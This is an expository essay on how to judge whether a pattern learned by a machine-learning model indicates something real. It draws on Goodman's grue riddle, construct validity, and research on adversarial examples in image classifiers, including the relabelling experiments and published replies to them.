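# How to decide whether a pattern learned by a model indicates something real

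## What it means for a regularity to indicate something

A machine-learning model finds statistical associations, or *regularities*, in data and uses them to predict. Some regularities hold because of a real feature of the thing under study, and a researcher can rely on these *indicators* as signs of that feature. Other regularities come from chance, data collection, or the learning method itself. The problem of distinguishing indicators from other regularities is older than machine learning. It appears in philosophy as a puzzle about induction, the inference from observed cases to new ones, and in psychology as the question of what a test measures. Machine learning has made the problem more urgent because models examine far more candidate patterns than a person could, and many of the patterns they find match no human concept.

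### How a classifier comes to rely on a pattern

Suppose engineers want to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They feed images that doctors have labelled to a network with millions of adjustable numbers and calculate how far its outputs fall from the labels. An algorithm then shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this step many thousands of times. Training strengthens responses that reduce the error, whether or not they have anything to do with lungs. If cloudy patches tend to appear in images labelled as pneumonia, training strengthens the network's response to them. If most of the sick patients came through one ward, and that ward's machine prints a small mark in the corner of its images, training strengthens the response to the mark for the same reason.

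A large network can also memorise its examples. To guard against this, engineers set some labelled images aside before training and score the network only on these *held-out data*. Memorised answers don't help with the held-out images, and a coincidence in the training images usually won't recur in them.

A common measure of a classifier's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say three patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients get 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on why the classifier ranked the patients that way.

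Held-out images normally come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images, so they also have the mark in the corner. A high AUC therefore shows that some regularity holds across that pool of images, but past success is a poor guide to whether it holds elsewhere.

### Green and grue

Some regularities give us reason to expect the same in new cases and others don't, a point the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made with his "new riddle of induction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* introduces the riddle with two examples. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that every man there is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, but the generalisation about copper is *lawlike*, meaning that its instances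 confirm it and it supports claims about cases that never arise, such as that a spoon would conduct if it were copper. Even if every man in the room were a third son, that would be no reason to think that a stranger would be one if he walked in.

What makes a generalisation lawlike? Goodman showed how hard the question is by inventing a word. Fix some future time *t*. An object *x* is *grue* if and only if

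- someone examines *x* before *t*, and *x* is green; or
- nobody examines *x* before *t*, and *x* is blue.

The definition groups stones into an odd class, partly by colour and partly by when somebody looks at them, so no stone has to change colour to belong to it.

Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before *t* and found every one green. Each "green" in the notebook could equally well be "grue", so the notebook supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses contradict each other about the first emerald examined after *t*, which will be green according to the first and blue according to the second. We can construct infinitely many such words, each with its own prediction.

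Held-out testing cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. If the gemologist set aside a third of the emeralds, framed both hypotheses on the rest, and then tested them on the stones set aside, both would score perfectly, because those stones also come from before *t*. Two hypotheses that differ only outside the pool of data will tie on every sample from inside it. The same problem arises in practice for the X-ray classifier, with "at the hospitals that supplied the images" in place of "before *t*".

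Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is rigged because its definition mentions a time by showing that this depends on which colour words a language treats as basic. He used a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are examined before *t* and blue, or not examined before *t* and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The two sets of definitions are symmetrical, so the logical form of the words doesn't show which set is better. There is still a real difference, because a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but it depends on what human eyes respond to, and a model need not share it.

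Goodman called a property *projectible* if its observed cases give reason to expect the same in new cases. His own account of projectibility rests on *entrenchment*, the record of a word's past use in predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the rule, a hypothesis is projectible when

1. it has some supporting instances,
2. it has no counterexamples,
3. some cases remain unexamined, and
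4. a rival with better entrenched words overrides it in no case, while every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden in this way.

"Green" has figured in countless past predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" wins the tie.

Entrenchment describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it does much less to show that they choose well. Goodman accepted this because he thought induction could have no deeper justification. Critics have doubted whether entrenchment even solves his riddle on its own terms, and *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* finds it inadequate as a solution. Entrenchment also puts learned patterns at a disadvantage, because a property that a network has only just picked out has no record of past use. When such a property conflicts with a familiar concept and the evidence supports both equally, entrenchment favours the familiar concept, even if the new property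 is the better guide.

The philosopher W. V. Quine offered a reason to trust the familiar concepts. He held that people find green things alike because they have an inborn sense of similarity. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he reasons that insofar as this sense fits the regularities of nature, it is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection". Ancestors who grouped things in ways that supported good predictions would have left more descendants. But Quine thought science should move beyond this inborn sense. Standards of similarity change as a person matures, and change again as theory develops and scientific hypotheses come to determine the groupings. Zoologists, for example, group whales with bats rather than sharks, even though whales look more like sharks.

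Quine gave a practical and defeasible reason to start from the similarities people notice. Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this does not show that properties people fail to notice are unprojectible. Buckner has in mind the *non-robust features* of image classifiers, which predict well on ordinary photographs, although a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse them. Human perception evolved with little pressure to track protein folding or the statistics of brain scans. So if a pattern makes sense to people, that is some evidence that it is real in the settings where human perception developed, but rather weak evidence at the frontier of a science.

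### Signal, noise and artifact

Engineers usually sort patterns into signal and noise, where noise is variation that predicts nothing in new data. Buckner adds a third category from signal processing, the *artifact*, which is a pattern created by how the data were collected or processed. Artifacts can predict very well, so a pattern that predicts held-out data may be an artifact rather than signal.

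Lens flare is an everyday example of a pattern that carries real information without depicting a real object. When a bright light strikes a camera lens, streaks and discs appear across the photograph. One can work out from them where the light source was and how intense it was, but they were not in the scene itself. Their appearance depends as much on the diameter of the lens and its filters as on the light source. Photographers are not misled because they understand what causes the flare.

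Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series rebuilds a signal as a sum of sine waves. Take a square wave, which jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. Its approximation by *n* sine waves is

$$f_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \dots + \frac{\sin (2n-1)x}{2n-1}\right).$$

Just after the square wave jumps up to its maximum of 1, the sum of sine waves rises above that maximum. With five sine waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18, one twentieth of a cycle after the jump. With 125, it still peaks at about 1.18, but one five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. Adding waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but no finite number of them removes it. The peak is therefore an excellent marker of where the signal jumps, but it overstates the signal's height by about 18 per cent.

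Neither case shows that every pattern that looks strange to people is an artifact. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most humans have three, so a bird can see a stark contrast in plumage that looks uniformly dull to a person. The success of a mating display may depend on that contrast. Buckner calls these extra colours real features of the plumage, although most people cannot see them, and adds that the example makes it harder to separate what is in the object from what the observer's processing adds. The experience of colour does depend on the eye, but the feathers reflect light differently whether or not anyone is looking, and a spectrometer could measure the difference. The flare, in contrast, depends on the camera, because changing the lens changes or removes the discs in the photograph while the scene stays the same.

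A pattern that a person fails to recognise could be signal, noise or artifact. Predictive success rules out only noise, so telling signal from artifact requires finding out how the pattern arises.

### Data and phenomena

*Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes two things a pattern might belong to, *data*, which are the particular records an investigator collects, and *phenomena*, which are the stable things in the world for which the records are evidence. The paper's main example is the melting point of lead, which nobody observes directly. An experimenter infers it from thermometer readings that differ slightly from one another. If the causes of this scatter are small, independent, and as likely to push a reading up as down, the mean of the readings is a good estimate of the melting point, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the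 number of readings. A hundred readings with a standard deviation of one degree give a standard error of a tenth of a degree. The mean need not match any single reading. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 degrees, but no theory will explain the exact value of an individual reading, which depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer, the observer's attention and much else.

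The scatter is noise, and more data will reduce its effect. Bogen and Woodward also describe a source of error that more data won't correct. In a standard method, the powdered lead sits inside a thin glass tube with the temperature sensor fixed to the outside, so the sensor and the lead are never at quite the same temperature. If this makes every reading half a degree too low, ten thousand readings will give a precise estimate that is still half a degree too low. An artifact is likewise as repeatable as the phenomenon, and a larger sample from the same apparatus only makes it look more convincing.

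A model can exploit anything that affected the records it trains on, including the sensor's position as well as the properties of the lead being measured. Bogen and Woodward's account suggests how to distinguish such influences from the phenomenon itself. Data are peculiar to one experimental set-up, whereas a phenomenon has "stable, repeatable characteristics" that quite different procedures can detect. In 1973 physicists at the European laboratory CERN detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, from about 100 of some 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. A separate American experiment detected them from electronic records, 8 out of roughly 330 in one crucial run. The two bodies of data had almost nothing in common except the phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward say that investigators will suspect an artifact when an alleged effect shows up in only one very specialised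 body of data, or changes greatly with the details of the detection procedure. Checking a finding with methods that do not share the same weaknesses is called *triangulation*.

Researchers can also disagree about which phenomenon their data are evidence for. Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber each found differences between patients with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain and healthy people. Milner concluded that the damage makes it hard to give up a failing strategy, while Teuber concluded that it disturbs the coordination of movement and sensation.

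### Why the purpose of the inquiry matters

Buckner notes that information scientists often define artifacts as features that processing introduces and that nobody intended or wanted. By this definition, the same streak of light can be an artifact in one picture and not in another. J. J. Abrams filled his 2009 film *Star Trek* with lens flares to suggest a future too bright for the frame to contain, so they are not artifacts by this definition. Similarly, an engineer who needs to know when a signal jumps will want to keep the Gibbs peak, but one who needs to know the signal's height has to remove the peak or allow for it.

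An investigator's purpose determines which phenomenon is of interest, and the facts about how a pattern arises then determine whether it is a sign of that phenomenon, so "artifact" is not just a name for whatever the investigator dislikes. The mark in the corner of the X-rays is an ideal indicator for a technician who wants to know which machine took an image, but a physician who wants to know about the patient's lungs should call it an artifact. They would still agree on where the mark comes from and what will happen when the ward buys a new machine, and no change in the physician's wishes could make the mark a symptom. Similarly, a viewer who mistakes one of Abrams's flares for a weapon's beam has misread the scene, however the film-makers felt about flares.

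A regularity can count as an indicator only if there is a phenomenon for it to indicate, and some questions have no answer because there is no such phenomenon. Buckner recalls the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. We can ask what colour the dress is if it is real. If a computer made the image, there might be nothing further to find out, because no actual dress exists.

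### Construct validity

Often nobody can inspect the phenomenon directly, as with anxiety. Psychologists who build tests for such attributes, or *constructs*, have to show that a test measures the attribute it is named after. The degree to which it does is its *construct validity*. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made this term standard in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That number and a description of the sample are a complete statement about prediction. Nobody has interpreted the correlation yet, so it would make no sense to ask for "another interpretation".

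Once someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone else can reply that perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. If X measures ambition, it should be worse at predicting sweat when the threat is to a student's money. Cronbach and Meehl give further results for the imaginary test. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, though it ought to track both if it measured ambition. No single figure is impressive, so the case for anxiety rests on how well the whole set fits what a theory of anxiety predicts, including the correlations that should be absent. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that ties a construct to observations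 and to other constructs a *nomological network*. They hold that a construct can at best be adopted, never proved correct.

Two of their remarks apply directly to learned patterns. First, a correlation can be too high. Psychologists initially choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, since it would be close to a measure of age. Second, a measure can become more trusted than the judgments first used to support it. People first accepted the expansion of mercury as a sign of heat because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. Mercury then proved more consistent than touch. Observers agreed on its readings, the melting points of samples of one material varied little, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why it worked. By then nobody would have corrected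 a thermometer by touch. People can thus adopt a measure because it agrees with their judgment and later use it to correct that judgment, which is a practical version of Quine's point about similarity.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that although the term "construct validity" is widely used, few researchers do the quantitative work with nomological networks that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Repeating a study does not solve this problem, because "without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative." A held-out test is a replication with the same limitation, since it does not establish that the measures are valid.

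### Three claims about one pattern

Suppose the X-ray classifier scores well, and its engineers notice a faint texture at the edge of the lung in the images it marks as pneumonia. A report that the network "has discovered a new sign of pneumonia" combines three claims, and each could be false while another is true.

**The texture predicts pneumonia in this population.** Held-out cases from the same population are the right evidence for this claim, if there are enough of them. The claim can be established without explaining why the texture and the disease occur together, but it doesn't imply that the texture predicts pneumonia in patients elsewhere.

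To support the claim that the texture indicates a feature of the disease, researchers need evidence from outside the original pool or knowledge of how the images were produced. They would look for the texture in pneumonia patients at hospitals with other machines, and preferably with a method other than X-ray. They would also have to rule out a *confounder*, a third factor such as age that is associated with both the texture and the diagnosis. Where possible, they would change the disease and see whether the texture changes with it. The texture can predict the disease poorly in one population and still indicate a feature of it. For example, fever is a sign of infection even on a ward where every patient has a fever, although it can't distinguish the infected patients there from the rest.

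**The network represents the texture and uses it.** This claim is about the network, so facts about lungs can't establish it. The texture might be a real sign of pneumonia that the engineers noticed themselves while the network was responding to the mark in the corner. To find out, they could remove only the texture from the images and check whether the scores fall. They could also look for an internal state of the network that varies with the texture. They would then have to alter that state and check whether the output changes, because information can be present in a network's activity without affecting its output.

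## Showing that the regularity is not an accident of the sample

Held-out cases are the right evidence for the claim that the lung texture predicts pneumonia in the population under study. But to show that the texture is not an accident of the sample, a researcher has to test it separately from the other patterns the model uses. Testing the whole model on held-out cases isn't enough, because a model can rely on many patterns at once. A classifier that uses eleven real regularities and one coincidence from its training images can still score well on new images, and a researcher can't tell from that score which of the twelve is the coincidence.

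People can crop out or cover a pattern they can see. The hardest cases are patterns that look like random speckle to people. Researchers studying a strange kind of mistake found that image classifiers rely on some of these patterns.

### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looks identical to the original, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon, with a confidence that Buckner gives as 99.3 per cent.

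Random speckle of the same strength usually has no such effect. The perturbation works because somebody calculates it from the model itself. Write $J(x, y)$ for the model's error on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. For each pixel value, one can calculate whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease the error. Goodfellow and colleagues' method moves every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error:

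$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right).$$

Adding $\eta$ to the image makes thousands of changes that all push the output the same way. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9 per cent of the altered digits wrong when $\epsilon$ was a quarter of the distance from black to white. A stronger network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Adding random noise of the same size to the network's training images hardly helped. Its error rate on the altered digits was still 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another.

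### The older explanation: overfitting

A model can do well on held-out images and then fail on images that look the same. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported this in deep networks, speculated that the inputs that fool a model are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to nearly every image that does, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

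Many researchers blamed adversarial examples on *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidental details of its training sample. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) explained how overfitting could produce them. A classifier divides the space of possible images with a boundary. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction of little variation, nearly all the images stay on their correct sides, but the boundary may now pass so close to them that a small change to an image moves it across. Tanay and Griffin showed that tilting can make a linear classifier arbitrarily vulnerable without changing its accuracy. In their experiments, the tilt depended on *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme solutions that engineers use to discourage overfitting. They concluded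 that the right amount would prevent the strongest adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) adopts the working hypothesis that the boundary tilts to fit noisy training points, and illustrates it with a training set that contains one such point.

Some of the evidence fitted this explanation badly. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models of different designs, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered image. A coincidence in one sample shouldn't recur in another. They also found that several standard remedies for overfitting did not make models significantly less vulnerable. They argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. If a model adds up $n$ pixel values multiplied by weights of average size $m$, then changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ can move the total by $\epsilon m n$,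 which grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the total for an unaltered image grows with $n$ too. When they enlarged images of digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool.

According to Buckner, the consensus until 2019 was that models are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they overfit. On this view, the perturbations exploit quirks of the training sample, so the patterns they alter are noise and should predict nothing about new images.

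### Useful features and robustly useful features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many adversarial perturbations work by altering non-robust features, which do predict the label in new images.

Their definitions make this precise for a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the whole population from which the sample comes. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

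$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

The product of label and feature is at least $\rho$ on average. The product is positive whenever the two have the same sign, so a large average means that the feature predicts the label well.

Now let an adversary add a perturbation $\delta$ to each input, chosen from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted changes. A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the average is still at least $\gamma$ when the adversary always makes the worst permitted choice. Write $w(x, y)$ for the lowest value to which the adversary can push the product on a given example. The condition is then

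$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(x, y)\right] \ge \gamma, \quad \text{where} \quad w(x, y) = \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta).$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. These definitions depend on human perception only through the choice of $\Delta$, because researchers normally allow only changes that a person would not notice.

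A non-robust feature can be the better predictor. An example with label $y$ might have two features with independent, normally distributed scatter. Feature 1 has mean $y$ and standard deviation 1, and feature 2 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05. Guessing the label from the sign of feature 1 is right 84.1 per cent of the time, because its mean is one standard deviation from zero. Guessing from the sign of feature 2 is right 97.7 per cent of the time, because its mean, though only 0.1 from zero, is two standard deviations away.

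Next, an adversary shifts each feature by 0.2 in the harmful direction. For a positive example, the mean of feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.8, which makes little difference. The mean of feature 2 falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and the feature's sign is now nearly always wrong.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the shift | $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f]$ after scaling | The same after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
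| Feature 1 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Feature 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The most accurate linear rule for this population adds feature 1 to 40 times feature 2 and takes the sign. It is right 98.7 per cent of the time on ordinary examples and 7.6 per cent after the shift. Training for accuracy alone will push a classifier towards this rule. The classifier will be fragile, but it will not have overfitted, because feature 2 is the better guide in the whole population.

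Feature 2 does not have to be something a person could point to. Suppose each of 400 pixels varies independently around a mean of $0.1y$ with standard deviation 1. A single pixel gives the right label only 54.0 per cent of the time. But the average of all 400 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so it is exactly feature 2. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 moves each one by a fifth of its standard deviation, but moves the average by four of its standard deviations.

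### The relabelling experiment

A model can be both accurate and fragile under either the overfitting explanation or the account of Ilyas and colleagues, so measuring accuracy and fragility can't show which is right. The two explanations differ on whether the altered patterns would predict anything if a model learned from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images.
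2. Choose a new target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the image very slightly, so that the classifier from step 1 assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the perturbed image as the target class. To a person, the picture still shows what it showed before, so the new label looks like a mistake.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
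6. Test the new classifier on the original test images, with no perturbations and with their correct labels.

They ran this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger collection, with its animal pictures grouped into nine broad classes. For CIFAR-10, the size limit on the perturbations would allow a change of about two brightness steps out of 255 in every colour value. The new classifiers reached these accuracies on the untouched test images:

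| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of that score is about 0.3 percentage points, so luck in the choice of test images cannot explain a score of 43.7 per cent. The ImageNet figures need more care because the nine classes differ greatly in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories, so answering "dog" every time might score well over half. But training on the relabelled images does not reward that answer, because the fixed rule moves the dogs' share of the labels to another class.

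The fixed-target result is stronger evidence than the random-target result, although its accuracy is lower. With random targets, what people see in a picture has almost no relation to the new label, so the new classifier must learn mostly from the perturbations. But the perturbations might only be slightly strengthening the visible signs of the target class. With fixed targets, the visible content perfectly predicts a wrong label, since every picture that looks like a cat is now labeled "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible cat would label the cats in the test set "deer" and score close to zero. It can beat guessing only if it learns from something that the perturbations changed, and if that same thing indicates the correct class in ordinary photographs.

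The two-feature example behaves the same way. We shift every example by 0.2 towards the opposite label, then give it that label. The examples now labelled +1 were originally negative, so their mean is −0.8 on feature 1 and +0.1 on feature 2. A new classifier learns to associate a positive label with a low feature 1 and a high feature 2. Only the feature 2 association holds on unmodified examples, yet the best linear rule for the relabelled data classifies 93.1 per cent of them correctly. If feature 2's relation to the label had been a coincidence of the training sample, the same rule would have been right only about 36 per cent of the time.

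Ilyas and colleagues ran a control using *adversarial training*, which trains a model on images perturbed to raise its error, so that it learns not to depend on fragile patterns. Perturbations calculated from such a model shouldn't contain those patterns. When they built the fixed-target training set with an adversarially trained model, the new classifier labelled 5.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It gave 65.5 per cent the label that the rule would assign, such as "deer" for a cat, so it had learned from what people see in the images. The classifier from the main experiment gave only 16.2 per cent that label. They also worried that years of reuse might have tuned the field's methods to the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, their classifiers scored 55 per cent with random targets and 44 per cent with fixed ones.

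### Transfer, and removing the fragile patterns

If the fragile patterns are properties of the data, separately trained models should tend to find the same ones, which would explain why a perturbation calculated for one model often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the first model's perturbations when trained normally. With only five designs, this is modest evidence, but there is no obvious reason overfitting would produce the correlation.

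"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment that removed fragile patterns from the training images. For each target image, the researchers adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same internal activity in an adversarially trained model, then gave it the target's label. The new image keeps the patterns that the adversarially trained model uses, while any others left from the starting photograph are unrelated to the label. A classifier given only ordinary training on these images scored 85.4 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set, and 48.2 per cent when an adversary could make small perturbations. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3 per cent and 4.5 per cent. So the same training method can produce a fragile or a fairly sturdy classifier, depending on which patterns the data contain.

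### Could visible features have leaked in?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raised the possibility that the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features, which the new classifier then learns. In the two-feature example with random targets, feature 1 starts out unrelated to the new label. Shifting every example by 0.2 towards its new label creates a small positive association, and a classifier could learn to use feature 1 in the correct direction from that alone.

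To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten simple, provably robust features. With random targets, it scored 23.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that figure matches the restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure in the table above is 63.3 per cent. Since guessing gives 10 per cent, the leak Goh detected accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. It could be larger, because more complicated robust features might reveal more. With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.81 per cent, which is below guessing. In the reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that leakage was a real concern and said it was a main reason they designed the fixed-target version. In that version, the visible features start out strongly associated with the wrong label, and a small perturbation is too weak to reverse that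 association. In the two-feature example, the mean of feature 1 among examples relabelled +1 moves only from −1 to −0.8.

### Two ways to be useful and non-robust

Goh (2019) asked in a separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, what such features might look like. A linear feature's robust usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the size of the permitted change. Goh broke CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs into their main components of variation and plotted each component's usefulness against its robustness. No single component was both useful and non-robust, but combining components produced such features in two ways, which Goh called *ensembles* and *containments*.

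An ensemble adds up many fragile features that are each nearly useless. The 400 pixels above are an ensemble, and Goh considers this kind closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For instance, suppose feature 3 has mean 0 whatever the label and a standard deviation of 0.05. If we multiply it by 20 and add it to feature 1, the sign of the sum gives the right label 76.0 per cent of the time, but only 1.2 per cent of the time after a worst-case shift of 0.2 in each of the two features. By the definitions, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power comes from feature 1 and its fragility comes from feature 3, which is noise.

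The definitions therefore fail to isolate the fragile predictive patterns they were meant to describe, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that the field needs a better definition. The fixed-target experiment is stronger evidence than this formal framework. Both Goh and the reply point out that if a model had learned only containments, the perturbations would alter only the useless ingredient. A new classifier would then attach the useful ingredient to the wrong label and do worse than guessing on untouched images, but the classifier in the experiment scored 43.7 per cent.

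### Learning from another model's mistakes

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a model can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on the test set, used it to relabel the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it labelled wrongly. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to photographs of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on the clothes with these labels correctly classified 91.04 per cent of real digits.

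Wallace interprets these results as *distillation*, the transfer of what one model has learned to another. On this view, the wrong labels are informative because a trained model produced them, and the relabelling experiment is a special case of distillation. The reply was that Ilyas and colleagues were proposing distillation too, as long as one asks what gets transferred. A model may label a horse on green grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a new model can learn that association from the mistake. The association will help on the test set only if frogs there also tend to have green backgrounds.

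The reply seems right that the patterns are not accidents. Distillation explains how information passes from one model to the next, but passing on a coincidence would not improve performance on unmodified images. Wallace's experiment with photographs of clothes does make it harder to say where the information lies. The photographs contain no handwritten digits, so the second network learned from them how the first network responds to shapes.

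### Perturbations that contain no feature

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents perturbations for which the relabelling experiment fails. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for perturbations that fooled the target network but not the other ten. These fooled the target at least 98.6 per cent of the time, but made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer at most 1.7 per cent of the time. For standard perturbations, the latter figure was 52.1 or 82.5 per cent, depending on how Nakkiran limited their size. When Nakkiran ran the fixed-target experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting classifiers got 2.5 and 2.8 per cent of the untouched test images right, and gave over 70 per cent of them the label that the rule would assign.

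Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can cause fragility by itself. The task was to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand very large perturbations here. But when a network was trained until it had fitted nearly every wrong label, a change of 0.01 per pixel could fool it on almost any test image. When Nakkiran stopped the training early, the network was robust.

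In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, eliminating overfitting won't make models robust. Nakkiran's result makes the original experiment more convincing, because it shows that relabelled images don't automatically teach a new model something useful. The test gives a negative result when the perturbations exploit a blind spot of one particular network.

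Engstrom and colleagues also cited the 43.7 and 16.2 per cent as evidence that models trained on the fixed-target images learn more from the fragile patterns than from the visible ones. Whether they do seems to depend on the settings. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard perturbations and a cap on the change to each pixel, the new classifier got 23.7 per cent of the test images right and gave 40.4 per cent the label the rule would assign. The fragile patterns still raised its score above guessing, but the visible ones had more influence.

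### How common are the blind spots?

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) try to measure how many ordinary perturbations exploit features of the data and how many exploit blind spots, which they call *adversarial bugs*. For each model under attack, they train four more of the same design from different random starting points. They average the four models' outputs on the original image and on the perturbed one, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes concerned. A value near 1 means the other models respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means they hardly react, so the weakness is probably peculiar to the model under attack.

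The mix depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 64.3 per cent had a value below 0.10 when each pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255. That share fell to 39.6 per cent at three steps, 14.5 per cent at five and 0.2 per cent at eight. The smallest perturbations that work therefore tend to exploit blind spots, while nearly all larger ones alter patterns that other models also use.

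Crawford and colleagues checked that the measure tracks something real. They repeated the relabelling experiment with standard perturbations and obtained 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. The figures dropped to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent with blind-spot perturbations, which were built not to affect the other models. The researchers also flipped the perturbed images and slightly cropped, rotated and recoloured them, as they had done with the training images. Standard perturbations still produced the target label 95.1 per cent of the time, but blind-spot perturbations did so only 3.9 per cent of the time, and the model usually went back to the correct label.

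Their measure assumes that models with the same design and training share only what they learned from the data. A weakness that the design always produced would therefore look like a feature of the data. The relabelling test guards against this error, because a shared weakness unrelated to the classes would not help to classify untouched photographs. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and that a single perturbation can involve both.

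### In the data, but perhaps not in the animal

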